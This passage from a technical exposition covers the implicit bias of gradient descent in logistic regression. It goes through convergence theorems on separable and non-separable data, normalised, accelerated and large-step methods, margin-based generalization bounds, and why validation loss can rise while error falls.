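By this formula, the weights are at (8.9, 0.69) when t = 1,000, 4.5 degrees from ū, and at (20.4, 0.69) when t = 1,000,000, 1.9 degrees from ū. The fourth example's vertical component of 0.8 also pushes w₂ upwards, but this push fades as the example's score grows. Late in training, it keeps w₂ only about 3.3/t above ln 2.

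The limiting direction classifies every training example correctly when the data are separable, but not here. The direction (1, 0) gives the input (0, 1) a score of zero, and only the offset v̄ makes the prediction positive. For inputs away from the vertical axis, the growing weight w₁ eventually outweighs the offset. For example, the input (−0.1, 1) lies just left of the axis, where there are no training examples. It is close to three training examples that are mostly positive, but its score, −0.1w₁ + w₂, turns negative once w₁ passes 6.9, soon after t = 300.

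In the earlier two-point example, w₂ settled at 0.231, which is a similar offset even though those data are separable. Wu, Braverman and Lee show that, under their assumptions, removing the support vectors' components along the max-margin direction leaves data that are not separable, so these data also have a finite best fit.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ji and Telgarsky state their theorem for the risk R(w), the average loss over the n examples. They assume that no example is longer than 1, that training starts from zero, and that the loss is logistic or exponential. Let inf R be the value that the risk approaches but may never reach. With step sizes η_j of at most 1,

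R(w(t)) − inf R ≤ e^‖v̄‖/t + (‖v̄‖² + (ln t)²/γ²) / (2 Σ η_j),

where the sum covers the first t steps. With a constant step size, the excess risk therefore shrinks at least as fast as (ln t)²/t, up to a constant. The bound is finite even though the minimum may lie infinitely far away.

The other two parts concern the weights. Let w_S(t) be the component of w(t) in S. With steps that shrink like 1/√j, and with O(·) hiding constants that do not depend on t,

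‖w_S(t) − v̄‖² = O((ln t)²/√t)

‖w(t)/‖w(t)‖ − ū‖² = O((ln n + ln ln t)/(γ² ln t)).

The first of these follows from the bound on the risk. The loss on the remainder curves upwards in every direction within S, so w_S(t) must be close to v̄ when the excess risk is small. The √t comes from the shrinking steps. With constant steps, the same argument gives (ln t)²/t.

Both rates bound squared distances, which the paper's abstract does not mention. For the direction, this only guarantees that the distance itself shrinks like √(ln ln t / ln t). At t = 1,000,000 that is 0.44, or an angle of about 25 degrees, ignoring constants, whereas the worked example was within 2 degrees by then. Ji and Telgarsky acknowledge that the method of Soudry and colleagues gives a faster rate on separable data, and say it is unclear whether that rate is possible on non-separable data. The worked example does achieve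 the faster rate, since its angle shrinks like 1/ln t.

The remainder also limits the step size. On separable data, any constant step size works for the logistic loss, because the loss flattens as the weights grow. Near v̄ the loss stays curved, and a step overshoots by more than the error it corrects when η exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature at the minimum. For the three examples on the vertical axis, the total loss has curvature 2/3 there, so the limit is 3. Even a step size that is stable near the minimum may not reach it from every starting point on nonseparable data. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) describes this gap and examines whether it closes when all inputs have the same length.

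### Why the direction converges

The proof is shortest for separable data and the exponential loss. Its main idea is to study the logarithm of the risk. Far from the origin the risk is almost flat, so its gradient says little about progress. The gradient of ln R is ∇R divided by R, and for the exponential loss this is minus a weighted average of the examples:

−∇ ln R(w) = Σ p_i x_i,

where p_i is exp(−w·x_i) divided by the sum of all n such exponentials.

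In its dual form, the margin γ is the length of the shortest weighted average of the examples, over all non-negative weights that sum to 1. The gradient of ln R has the same length as one of these averages, so its length is at least γ, however large w is. The weights q̄_i that attain the minimum satisfy Σ q̄_i x_i = γū. In the two-point example, they are ⅓ and ⅔, and the average is (1, 0).

Since w/‖w‖ and ū both have length 1,

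½‖w/‖w‖ − ū‖² = 1 − ū·w/‖w‖,

and the task is to show that ū·w is nearly as large as ‖w‖. By the dual form, γ(ū·w) = Σ q̄_i(w·x_i), an average of the scores. The Fenchel–Young inequality relates this average to the risk. For any function g it says that q·z ≤ g(z) + g*(q), where g*(q) is the largest value that q·z − g(z) takes over all z. Ji and Telgarsky take g(z) to be the logarithm of the average of the exponentials exp(z_i), for which g*(q̄) is at most ln n. Setting z_i = −w·x_i then gives

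Σ q̄_i(w·x_i) ≥ −ln R(w) − ln n.

It is easy to check this last line directly. If the lowest score is s, the average on the left is at least s. The sum nR(w) includes the term e^(−s), so it is at least that large, which means that s is at least −ln(nR(w)). Substituting into the formula for the distance gives

½‖w/‖w‖ − ū‖² ≤ 1 + (ln R(w) + ln n)/(γ‖w‖).

What remains is to show that ln R falls quickly enough as the weights grow. Because ∇R = R∇ ln R, a step of size η_j on the risk is a step of size h_j = η_j R(w(j)) on its logarithm. Let g_j be the length of ∇ ln R at that point. The weights then move a distance h_j g_j, and Ji and Telgarsky show that ln R falls by at least

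h_j g_j² − ½h_j² g_j².

Since g_j ≥ γ, the first term is at least γ times the distance moved. The distances moved add up to at least ‖w(t)‖, so the first terms add up to at least γ‖w(t)‖. The second terms add up to at most 1 over all of training, because each is no larger than the fall in R on that step, and R starts at 1. As ln R starts at 0,

ln R(w(t)) ≤ 1 − γ‖w(t)‖.

In the bound on the distance, −γ‖w‖ divided by γ‖w‖ is −1, which cancels the leading 1. The result is

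‖w/‖w‖ − ū‖² ≤ (2 + 2 ln n)/(γ‖w‖).

The lowest score of a vector of length ‖w‖ is at most γ‖w‖, so ln R is at least −γ‖w‖ − ln n. Gradient descent stays within 1 + ln n of this lower bound throughout training, and a long vector can be that close only if it points almost exactly along ū. Ji and Telgarsky use their risk bound again to turn the bound on direction into a rate in t. Low risk requires a long weight vector, so ‖w(t)‖ must grow at least about as fast as ln t.

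For the logistic loss, the argument applies only once every example has a small loss. From then on, the logistic and exponential losses are within a factor of two of each other. The weights accumulated before that point add the ln ln t term to the rate.

The proof needs a larger change for mixed data, because the risk no longer tends to zero, while the gradient of ln R does. Ji and Telgarsky replace R with the excess risk, R − inf R, and consider two cases. If most of the excess comes from the separable part of the data, the gradient has a large component along ū. If most of it comes from the rest, the curvature of the loss within S guarantees a large gradient there. In both cases the size of the gradient is at least roughly γ times the excess risk, so the same cancellation works, with an extra term for the bounded component of w in S.

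### An inequality that keeps the distance

The bound on the risk comes from a separate inequality, which later authors have adapted to several other problems. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, give a clean version. If the risk is convex, training starts from zero and the constant step size η is at most 1 divided by the largest curvature, then for every comparison point z,

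2ηt(R(w(t)) − R(z)) + ‖w(t) − z‖² ≤ ‖z‖².

The proof follows the squared distance to z through one step:

‖w(j+1) − z‖² = ‖w(j) − z‖² + 2η∇R(w(j))·(z − w(j)) + η²‖∇R(w(j))‖².

By convexity, the dot product in the middle term is at most R(z) − R(w(j)). The last term is at most 2η(R(w(j)) − R(w(j+1))), because a step of this size lowers the risk by at least half of η‖∇R‖². Adding the two gives

‖w(j+1) − z‖² ≤ ‖w(j) − z‖² + 2η(R(z) − R(w(j+1))).

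Summing the one-step version over t steps, and using the fact that the risk never rises, gives the inequality. The one-step version also shows that each step brings the weights closer to every point whose risk is no higher than the risk after that step.

To bound the risk, Ji and Telgarsky drop the squared distance and choose z = v̄ + (ln t/γ)ū, a point on the ray. At z, the loss on the remainder is as low as possible and every separable example has a score of at least ln t − ‖v̄‖, so R(z) exceeds inf R by at most e^‖v̄‖/t. The squared length of z is ‖v̄‖² + (ln t)²/γ², which is much smaller than t. Standard bounds compare gradient descent with a minimum, which may not exist here. Ji and Telgarsky avoid this problem by comparing it with a point that moves outwards along the ray only logarithmically in t.

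Keeping the squared distance gives information about the weights. If R(z) ≤ R(w(t)), the first term of the inequality is not negative, so

‖w(t) − z‖ ≤ ‖z‖, and therefore ‖w(t)‖ ≤ 2‖z‖.

The weights are never more than twice as long as any vector that does at least as well, even though the algorithm has no penalty on length and no step that shortens the weights.

The idea goes back to the perceptron, an early learning rule that adds x_i to the weights whenever it misclassifies example i. Albert Novikoff's proof of 1962 bounds the number of mistakes by following the dot product w·ū, and the same bound comes from following a distance. Let z = ū/γ, which gives every example a score of at least 1. When the perceptron makes a mistake on x_i, w·x_i is at most zero, so

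‖w + x_i − z‖² = ‖w − z‖² + 2w·x_i − 2z·x_i + ‖x_i‖² ≤ ‖w − z‖² − 1,

because ‖x_i‖ is at most 1. Every mistake lowers the squared distance to z by at least 1. That squared distance starts at 1/γ² and can't become negative, so the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes.

Ji and Telgarsky adapt Novikoff's argument to the logistic and exponential losses. These losses have no clear-cut mistakes to count, so they instead add up the slopes of the loss on the separable examples, multiplied by the step sizes, and measure progress relative to the moving point (ln t/γ)ū. This shows that ‖w(t)‖ is eventually at most 4 ln t/γ². Combined with the lower bound from the previous proof, this means that ‖w(t)‖ grows in proportion to ln t.

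Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, call this kind of guarantee a weak implicit bias, as opposed to a strong one, which identifies where training ends up. A method can have the weak bias without the strong one. The perceptron, for example, stops as soon as it classifies everything correctly, and *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* points out that its margin has no reasonable lower bound.

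The weak guarantee holds from the first step for any convex loss with bounded curvature, whether or not the tail is exponential. Ji and Telgarsky's rate for the direction, though, with the logistic loss on separable data, applies only once t/(ln t)³ is at least n/γ⁴, which takes more than ten billion steps with n = 100 examples and a margin of γ = 0.1. Hu and colleagues remark that analyses of this type usually discard the distance term, but they keep it to show that a reinforcement learning method stays near a good policy throughout training.

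### The best solution of the same length

Gradient descent also stays close to the solutions that explicit regularisation would give. Let w̄(B) be the vector with the lowest risk among all those of length at most B. As B grows, these vectors trace out the regularisation path, which Rosset and colleagues had earlier described using a penalty instead of a limit on length. Ji and Telgarsky compare w(t) with w̄(‖w(t)‖), the lowest-risk vector no longer than w(t). They prove that both converge in direction to ū and that their components in S converge to v̄, with the same rates for w(t) as for w̄(‖w(t)‖).

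The final bound in the proof for the direction also applies to the best solution, because the Fenchel–Young step uses only a vector's length and risk. The best solution has the same length as w(t) and a risk at least as low.

*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, by Ji and Telgarsky with Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire, later removed the requirement that the loss have an exponential tail. It shows that if either gradient descent or the regularization path converges in direction, the other converges to the same direction. This also holds for mixed data if the loss is convex, has positive curvature everywhere and decreases to zero. Within S, both paths converge to v̄, which now depends on the loss. Perpendicular to S, both grow without limit, and any direction they converge to has a margin of at least γ²/(8m) on the m separable examples. A small constant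 step size is enough, whereas the 2018 theorem used shrinking steps for mixed data. The newer result gives no convergence rate.

Half of the proof applies the one-step inequality. Suppose gradient descent converges in direction to ū, but for arbitrarily large B the best solution w̄(B) points somewhere else. Before reaching length B, gradient descent passes near the point on the line through ū that is closest to w̄(B), and then moves away from w̄(B). But no vector of length at most B has a lower risk than w̄(B), so every step up to that length must bring the weights closer to it. This is a contradiction, so w̄(B) must also converge in direction to ū.

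Neither result says how close the paths are early in training. Wu and colleagues answer this by comparing w(t) with u, the minimiser of R(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖², where the penalty strength λ is 1/(ηt). Dividing the retained-distance inequality by 2ηt, with z = u, gives

R(w(t)) + (λ/2)‖w(t) − u‖² ≤ R(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖².

The right-hand side is exactly the penalised objective at its minimum. Because the penalty curves upwards, the objective at w(t) must exceed this minimum by at least (λ/2)‖w(t) − u‖²:

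R(u) + (λ/2)‖u‖² + (λ/2)‖w(t) − u‖² ≤ R(w(t)) + (λ/2)‖w(t)‖².

Adding the two lines and cancelling terms gives ‖w(t) − u‖² ≤ ½‖w(t)‖². So at every step of training, the angle between w(t) and u is at most 45 degrees, and the length of w(t) is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u. Both bounds hold for any convex loss with bounded curvature, though the 45-degree bound is loose.

On separable data with the logistic loss, the angle between the two weight vectors tends to zero, but the distance between them may not. Wu and colleagues prove that if the support vectors with positive dual weights span the data, then for a suitable choice of λ at each t the distance tends to zero, even though both vectors grow without bound. They also give a counterexample in which the distance does not tend to zero. It has two positive examples, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂) with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1, much like the degenerate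 pair (1, 0) and (1, 1) of the previous section. For the degenerate pair, gradient flow makes w₂ grow roughly like ln w₁. Setting the gradient of the penalised objective to zero gives w₂e^(w₂) ≈ w₁ for large w₁, so on the regularisation path w₂ grows like ln w₁ − ln ln w₁. The gap of ln ln w₁ grows without bound, though it is still below 2 when w₁ is 1,000. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the distance always tends to either zero or infinity, depending on the geometry of the data.

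## How slowly does the margin grow, and can it be made to grow faster?

With a small constant step size, halving the gap between the classifier's margin and the maximum γ requires squaring the number of steps. The gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so late steps barely move the weights. Step rules that compensate for the shrinking gradient can reach most of the maximum margin in thousands or hundreds of steps. Very large steps also lower the loss faster, although it rises and falls at first, but the guarantees for them mostly concern the loss rather than the margin.

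### Small constant steps

The rates follow from the formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t). For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded while the length of w grows like log t, so the distance between w/‖w‖ and the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues show that the margin gap, γ minus the margin of w(t), also shrinks like 1/log t, and the loss shrinks like 1/t. On the degenerate datasets, the distance to the max-margin direction may shrink only like log log t/log t, but the rates for the margin gap and the loss hold for every separable dataset.

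In the two-point example, where γ = 1, the margin gap is about 0.231/(ln t + 0.637). It is 0.08 at t = 10, 0.03 at t = 1,000 and 0.016 at t = 1,000,000. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 10^100 steps, and by then the loss would be about 10^−100. The margin gap, direction error and loss in this example shrink no faster than the theorem guarantees, so all three rates are tight.

Ji and Telgarsky's 2018 rate is slower because their proof bounds the squared distance by a multiple of 1/‖w‖. For almost all datasets, the part of w perpendicular to the max-margin direction stays bounded, so the true squared distance shrinks like 1/‖w‖². But their bound for the exponential loss, (2 + 2 ln n)/(γ‖w‖), has explicit constants.

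With n = 100 examples and a margin of γ = 0.1, the weights need a length of about 11,200 to guarantee a squared error of 0.01 (an angle of about 6 degrees). Ji and Telgarsky also prove that the length is at most 4 ln(t)/γ², or 400 ln t here, so the guarantee cannot apply before about 10^12 steps. But the formula of Soudry and colleagues gives a length closer to (ln t)/γ, or 10 ln t, which would reach 11,200 only after something like 10^487 steps.

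Ji and Telgarsky (2019) later recovered the faster rate in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*. They proved that with the exponential loss and a constant step size, the direction error is O(ln n/ln t) for data drawn from a continuous distribution. The dependence on n matters because ln t grows so slowly that offsetting even a factor of ln n can take an enormous number of steps.

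They also gave a dataset on which the error is that large. After the change of sign, it has one example at (0.1, 0) and n − 1 copies of (0.2, 0.2). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), and the single example is the only support vector. Early in training, the copies outweigh this example and increase w₂. By the time the copies' scores are high enough for their influence to fade, w₂ has reached at least ln n − ln 2, and it never decreases afterwards.

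A different loss doesn't improve the rate in general. Nacson and colleagues proved, under some technical conditions, that exponential tails give the best rate with a fixed step size. If the slope of the loss falls like exp(−u^ν) with ν below 1, the margin gap still shrinks like 1/log t but with a larger constant. In the two-point example the gap is about 0.231/(ν ln t), so a tail of exp(−√u) doubles the gap. A lighter tail such as exp(−u²) would help in that example, but it makes the weights grow only like √(log t), and on some datasets the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√(log t). Nacson and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising and say they have no intuitive explanation for it.

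### Dividing the gradient by the loss

Late in training, the gradient is roughly as small as the loss, so step t moves the weights by a distance proportional to 1/t, and the total distance grows only like log t. Turning a long weight vector by a noticeable angle requires moving it a distance comparable to its length. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* uses this to explain why Adam's direction also changes so late.

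Normalised gradient descent removes the slowdown by dividing the gradient by the loss:

w(t+1) = w(t) − θ_t ∇R(w(t))/R(w(t)).

With the exponential loss and inputs of length at most 1, the length of ∇R/R is between γ and 1. Each step therefore covers a distance of at least γθ_t, however small the loss is. The method is ordinary gradient descent with step size θ_t/R, which grows exponentially if θ_t is constant.

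For infinitely small steps, normalising the gradient changes only the speed. In the two-point example, normalised gradient flow follows the same path as ordinary gradient flow, but w₁ grows at a rate of exactly 1. At time 1,000 the margin gap is about 0.0002, which ordinary flow would reach only at about t = 10^434.

With steps of finite size, the proof has to control the error that each step introduces. The margin is at least −ln(nR)/‖w‖, so the bound depends on how much ln R decreases per unit of distance the weights move. If ln R were linear, it would decrease by at least γ per unit. Because ln R is curved, it can decrease by less, and with θ_t = 1 the standard estimate guarantees only γ/2 per unit, which would give only half the maximum margin. Nacson and colleagues avoided this by shrinking the steps, with θ_t = 1/√(t+1), and proved that the margin gap is O(log t/√t).

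Ji and Telgarsky showed in the 2019 paper that the steps don't need to shrink. Their argument follows each example's share of the normalised gradient, the p_i of the previous section, which is proportional to exp(−w·x_i). A normalised step adds θ Σ p_j x_j to the weights, so it multiplies exp(−w·x_i) by exp(−θ x_i·Σ p_j x_j). Examples whose scores the step raises most lose some of their share to the others. This is exactly mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that here multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them, and the function it minimises is

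f(p) = ½‖Σ p_i x_i‖².

By the dual form of the margin, the shortest weighted average of the examples is γū. As the shares approach a minimum of f, the steps themselves therefore turn towards ū. Both f and ln R have bounded curvature, and Ji and Telgarsky use the two facts together to show that the error stays below ½ over the whole of training, instead of growing with every step. For any non-increasing sequence θ_t of at most 1, starting from zero weights, this gives

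margin of w(t) ≥ γ − (1 + ln n)/‖w(t)‖ ≥ γ − (1 + ln n)/(γ Σ θ_j).

With θ_t = 1, the gap is at most (1 + ln n)/(γt). The direction error is O(ln n/t) for data drawn from a continuous distribution, and this rate is also provably tight.

The differences are large in problems of realistic size. With n = 100 and γ = 0.1 again, guaranteeing 90% of the maximum margin takes about 5,600 iterations with a constant normalised step size and, by the bound of Nacson and colleagues, about 49 million with a shrinking one. With an ordinary constant step size of 1, the weights must reach length 560, which takes more than 10^24 iterations.

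These figures are for the exponential loss. For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky's guarantee begins only after (256 ln n)²/γ² steps, about 140 million here, though much of that is probably slack in the proof. They note that practitioners rarely use step sizes that grow this quickly, and that it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to deep learning.

In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) constructed transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in which each layer performs exactly one step of normalised gradient descent on labelled examples in the input. As the number of layers grows, the output approaches the max-margin direction for those examples.

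### Adding momentum

Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, reversed the argument. If gradient descent on the weights amounts to minimising f over the shares, a faster way of minimising f might yield a faster way of training the weights. They applied Nesterov acceleration, a standard technique that reuses earlier gradients, which brings f within O(1/t²) of its minimum instead of O(1/t). Translated back to the weights, the method is

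g(t) = (t/(t+1)) (g(t−1) + ∇R/R)

w(t+1) = w(t) − (g(t) + ∇R/R),

with ∇R/R evaluated at w(t). The vector g(t) is a running sum of normalised gradients in which the one from step j has weight j/(t+1). These weights add up to t/2, so the steps lengthen in proportion to t and the length of w grows like t².

A longer vector has a better direction only if its perpendicular part stays small, and it was not clear in advance that momentum would preserve the implicit bias. Ji and colleagues proved that the margin gap is at most

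4(1 + ln n)(1 + 2 ln(t+1)) / (γ(t+1)²).

In the example with n = 100 and γ = 0.1, this guarantees 90% of the maximum margin after about 550 steps.

The same run also gives an estimate of the maximum margin, even if no separator exists. With γ set to 0 for non-separable data, 4‖g(t)‖²/t² is at least γ² and at most γ² + 8 ln n/(t+1)². With 100 examples, a value close to zero after 1,000 steps would rule out any separator with a margin above about 0.006.

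Ji and colleagues tested the method on images of the digits 0 and 1, which are separable. On these images, the earlier methods based on the exponential loss had all been slower than the batch perceptron, which maximises the margin directly. On the digits 3 and 5, which are not separable, the batch perceptron did badly, while the exponential-loss methods still reached good test accuracy. Ji and colleagues had no theory to explain that accuracy. Zhang and Cao also cite a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues that adapts its step size exponentially and converges at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

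### Steps so large that the loss oscillates

The methods above keep θ_t small enough for the loss, or a related quantity, to fall steadily. Wu, Braverman and Lee showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges even without this steady fall, but the constants in their bounds grew exponentially with the step size, so they could not show any benefit from large steps. *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) showed that large steps can be beneficial.

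Two examples of the kind they use are (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.4975), for which γ = 0.1 and the max-margin direction is (1, 0). Gradient descent on the average logistic loss starts from zero with a step size of η = 100. The loss rises from 0.69 to 2.8, 5.6 and 8.5 over the first three steps, because each correction of one example overshoots and misclassifies the other. But w₁, which raises both scores, grows by almost 5 per step. At step 14, w₁ reaches 66, both examples are classified correctly, and the loss is 0.0014. With η = 1, getting the loss that low takes about 70,000 steps.

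Wu and colleagues prove that once the loss is at most 1/η, it falls at every later step. For separable data with inputs of length at most 1, this happens within

(60/γ²) max{η, n, e, ((η+n)/η) ln((η+n)/η)}

steps. That is a generous limit, since it allows 600,000 steps in the example. After the oscillation ends, the loss shrinks like 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors. A larger η therefore lengthens the first phase but speeds up the second. Given a budget of T steps, with T at least 120 max{e, n}/γ², the choice η = γ²T/120 balances the two and gives a final loss of O((log T)²/T²). On examples of the form used above, with γ below 0.1, any constant step size for which the loss never rises leaves a loss of at least a constant times 1/t. The oscillation is therefore necessary for the speed-up.

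Their proof adapts the inequality that tracks the squared distance to a comparison point z. In the usual version, η has to be small so that the fall in the loss can absorb the term η²‖∇R‖². Wu and colleagues instead split the comparison point into z₁ + z₂, with z₂ = (η/2γ)ū. Let G be the average size of the slopes of the loss over the examples. Every example has a score of at least γ under ū, so the dot product of the gradient with z₂ contributes at most −η²G to the change in squared distance. The squared gradient adds at most η²G², which is no larger because the logistic slope never exceeds 1. The two terms cancel for any η, leaving

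‖w(j+1) − z‖² ≤ ‖w(j) − z‖² + 2η(R(z₁) − R(w(j))).

Summing this over the steps bounds the average loss even while individual losses jump up and down.

Researchers are still studying how long the oscillation can last. Wu and colleagues conjectured that their limit, especially its dependence on n, could be improved, and *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) addresses the question.

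For a fixed η, the limiting direction is still the max-margin one. But if η grows with the budget T, the bound on the length of the weights grows too, and Wu and colleagues could not prove a good margin. The weights may be very long when the oscillation stops, and after that they move only logarithmically, so a poor direction would last. In the example, the margin at step 14 is 0.096, close to the maximum of 0.1, but no theorem guarantees this.

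Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, combined large steps with normalisation. For the exponential loss, their step size is η/R(w(t)), which is normalised gradient descent with θ_t = η and no upper limit on η. This is the same as gradient descent on ln R with a constant step. Since the slope of ln R is at most 1, the splitting argument works even for the exponential loss, where large constant steps on R itself can fail to converge. They prove that the average w̄ of the weight vectors so far satisfies

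R(w̄) ≤ exp(−γ²η/4) once t ≥ 1/γ².

With γ = 0.1, a hundred steps are enough to reach any target loss if η is large enough. For a loss of one millionth, η has to be about 5,500. If the loss is not allowed to rise at any step, the number of steps needed on some datasets grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1 over the target loss.

A low enough loss means every example is correctly classified, so this method finds a separator within 1/γ² steps. The perceptron has the same guarantee. The two behave alike when η is large because the logistic loss is close to max(0, −u) when |u| is large, and the perceptron is gradient descent on max(0, −u), one example at a time.

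Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method that moves only along combinations of gradients over the full dataset, some dataset with margin γ takes at least min{ln n/(8 ln 2), 1/(30γ²)} steps to separate. They therefore call their method minimax optimal, meaning that no such method does better in the worst case, apart from constant factors. The claim depends on allowing n to be exponentially large in 1/γ². With γ = 0.1, the second term is smaller only when n exceeds about 100 million, and with n = 100 the bound is less than one step. For moderate n, the momentum method can be faster. It is guaranteed to reach a quarter of the maximum margin after 4√(ln n)/γ steps, or 86 in the running example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best possible trade-off between n and γ is unknown.

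Their loss bound also gives only a weak guarantee on the margin. After t steps of length at most η, the average w̄ has norm at most ηt/2, and for large t and η the bound implies that its lowest score is at least about γ²ηt/4. Dividing the score by the norm guarantees a margin of only about γ²/2, which is 5% of the maximum when γ = 0.1.

The table lists the guarantees, all for separable data.

| Method | Step rule | Rate | Further assumptions | Source |
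|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, small steps | Constant η below the stability limit | Loss 1/t; margin gap 1/log t; direction error 1/log t | Exponential tail; direction rate for almost all datasets | Soudry and colleagues |
| Normalised, shrinking steps | θ_t = 1/√(t+1) | Margin gap log t/√t | Exponential loss | Nacson and colleagues |
| Normalised, constant steps | θ_t = 1 | Margin gap ln n/(γt) | Exponential loss; logistic with smaller steps, after a warm-up | Ji and Telgarsky |
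| Normalised with momentum | θ_t = 1, momentum t/(t+1) | Margin gap ln n · ln t/(γt²) | Exponential loss | Ji and colleagues |
| Gradient descent, large steps | Constant η = γ²T/120 | Loss (log T)²/(γ⁴T²) after T steps | Logistic loss; T ≥ 120 max{e, n}/γ² | Wu and colleagues |
| Normalised, large steps | η/R(w(t)), any η | Loss exp(−γ²η/4) after 1/γ² steps | Exponential loss, or logistic with a similar rule; averaged weights | Zhang and colleagues |

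### Large steps when no line separates the data

The splitting argument requires a vector ū that gives every example a positive score. Non-separable data has no such vector, and large steps can keep gradient descent from converging. The three examples on the vertical axis in the previous section show this. Their total loss is 2 log(1 + e^(−w)) + log(1 + e^w), which has its minimum at w = ln 2 and a stability limit of η = 3. With η = 2 ln 5 ≈ 3.22, gradient descent started at w = 0 alternates between 0 and ln 5 forever, because the slope is −½ at 0 and +½ at ln 5.

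A step size below the stability limit doesn't always prevent a cycle. Suppose the input 1 appears 200 times, labelled positive 110 times and negative 90 times, and the input 40 appears once, labelled positive. The total loss is lowest near w = 0.20, where its curvature is about 50, so the stability limit is 2/50 = 0.04. With η = 0.03, gradient descent converges to the minimum if it starts close by, but from w = 0 it settles into a cycle between about −0.10 and 1.53. Whenever w is negative, the model misclassifies the input 40, which is so much larger than the others that its gradient moves w far past the minimum in the next step. The other 200 examples then move w back below zero.

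## Does a larger margin make the classifier better on new data?

If some linear classifier labels every possible input correctly, a larger margin lowers the theoretical upper bound on error on new data. Even then, training doesn't have to reach the maximum margin, because the classifier predicts well long before the direction of its weights converges. When the labels are noisy, the max-margin classifier can be much worse than the classifiers gradient descent produces earlier in training.

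### What a margin guarantees

Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first error bound of this kind in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved a version that matches the known lower bound. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the new data, and no input is longer than 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the max-margin classifier mislabels a new example with probability at most

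c (ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n),

where c is a fixed constant and γ is at least 1/√n. The same bound holds for any other classifier that separates the training data, with its own margin in place of γ.

The number of input dimensions doesn't appear in the bound. The proof projects the data at random onto k dimensions and rounds each classifier to a point on a grid. If a classifier has a large margin γ, this distortion doesn't change its predictions on most examples, so k only needs to be about ln(γ²n)/γ². The number of classifiers on the grid is exponential in k, and a standard argument for finite sets bounds the error by roughly k/n.

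With γ = 0.1 and 100,000 examples, the first term in the brackets is 0.0079. It rises to 0.0095 for a classifier with 90% of the maximum margin, and to 0.026 for one with half of it. These are not error rates, because the constant c is unspecified, but they show that the last tenth of the margin adds little to the guarantee.

The bound is also a worst case. The matching lower bound shows that for some distributions, some classifier with the given margin has an error about as large as the bound. The bound doesn't imply that the error falls whenever the margin rises.

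Noisy labels make the guarantee uninformative. If every classifier errs on at least, say, 10% of new examples, the bound cannot fall below 10%, so γ²n must stay below some constant. Even if the training data are still separable, their maximum margin must then shrink at least as fast as 1/√n.

### Why validation loss rises

Practitioners often decide when to stop training by watching the loss on a validation set, a set of examples kept out of training. Soudry and colleagues advise watching the classification error on that set instead, because the loss can rise while the classifier improves.

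Their reason follows from the formula w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t). Suppose the max-margin classifier gets one validation example x wrong, so that ŵ·x = −a for some positive a. The score of this example at step t is −a log t + ρ(t)·x, and its logistic loss is

log(1 + t^a e^(−ρ(t)·x)) ≈ a log t − ρ(t)·x.

Since ρ(t) becomes negligible next to log t, the loss on this example grows like log t. The losses on validation examples that ŵ classifies correctly shrink towards zero and cannot offset this growth. A single mistake therefore makes the total validation loss grow without limit, even if the number of mistakes never changes.

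In the two-point example, ŵ = (1, 0) misclassifies a validation example at (−0.5, 1), again after the change of sign. The loss on this example rises from about 3.6 at t = 1,000 to 7.0 at t = 1,000,000, as the model's probability for the correct label falls from 2.8% to 0.09%. The boundary has hardly moved, but the weight vector has grown longer, which makes every prediction more confident.

Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition, trained on CIFAR-10. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the norm is that of the last layer's weights.

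| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled, while the validation error fell by 3.5 percentage points. Stopping when the validation loss was lowest would have produced a worse classifier. The norm grew roughly as the theory predicts for a linear model, by about 3.2 per unit of ln t up to epoch 400 and 3.1 after that.

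These figures are suggestive, but they don't test the theorem. The network is not linear, all its layers were changing at once, and Soudry and colleagues trained it with momentum and stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. They did not report its margin. The training loss fell more than 3,000-fold between epochs 50 and 4,000, whereas the 1/t rate for linear models would give an 80-fold drop. Most of the improvement in validation error came while the network was still learning to fit the training set. After epoch 400, when the training error was already 0.07%, the validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Growing margins may explain that later drop, but the earlier gains could reflect a better fit.

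### Good predictions long before the limit

The direction converges only logarithmically, so an explanation that relied on reaching the limit would explain little about any real training run. *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2021) proves a guarantee that holds at every step. It assumes that the whole population is separable, meaning that one classifier has a margin of at least γ on every input the distribution can produce. This is a much stronger assumption than separable training data.

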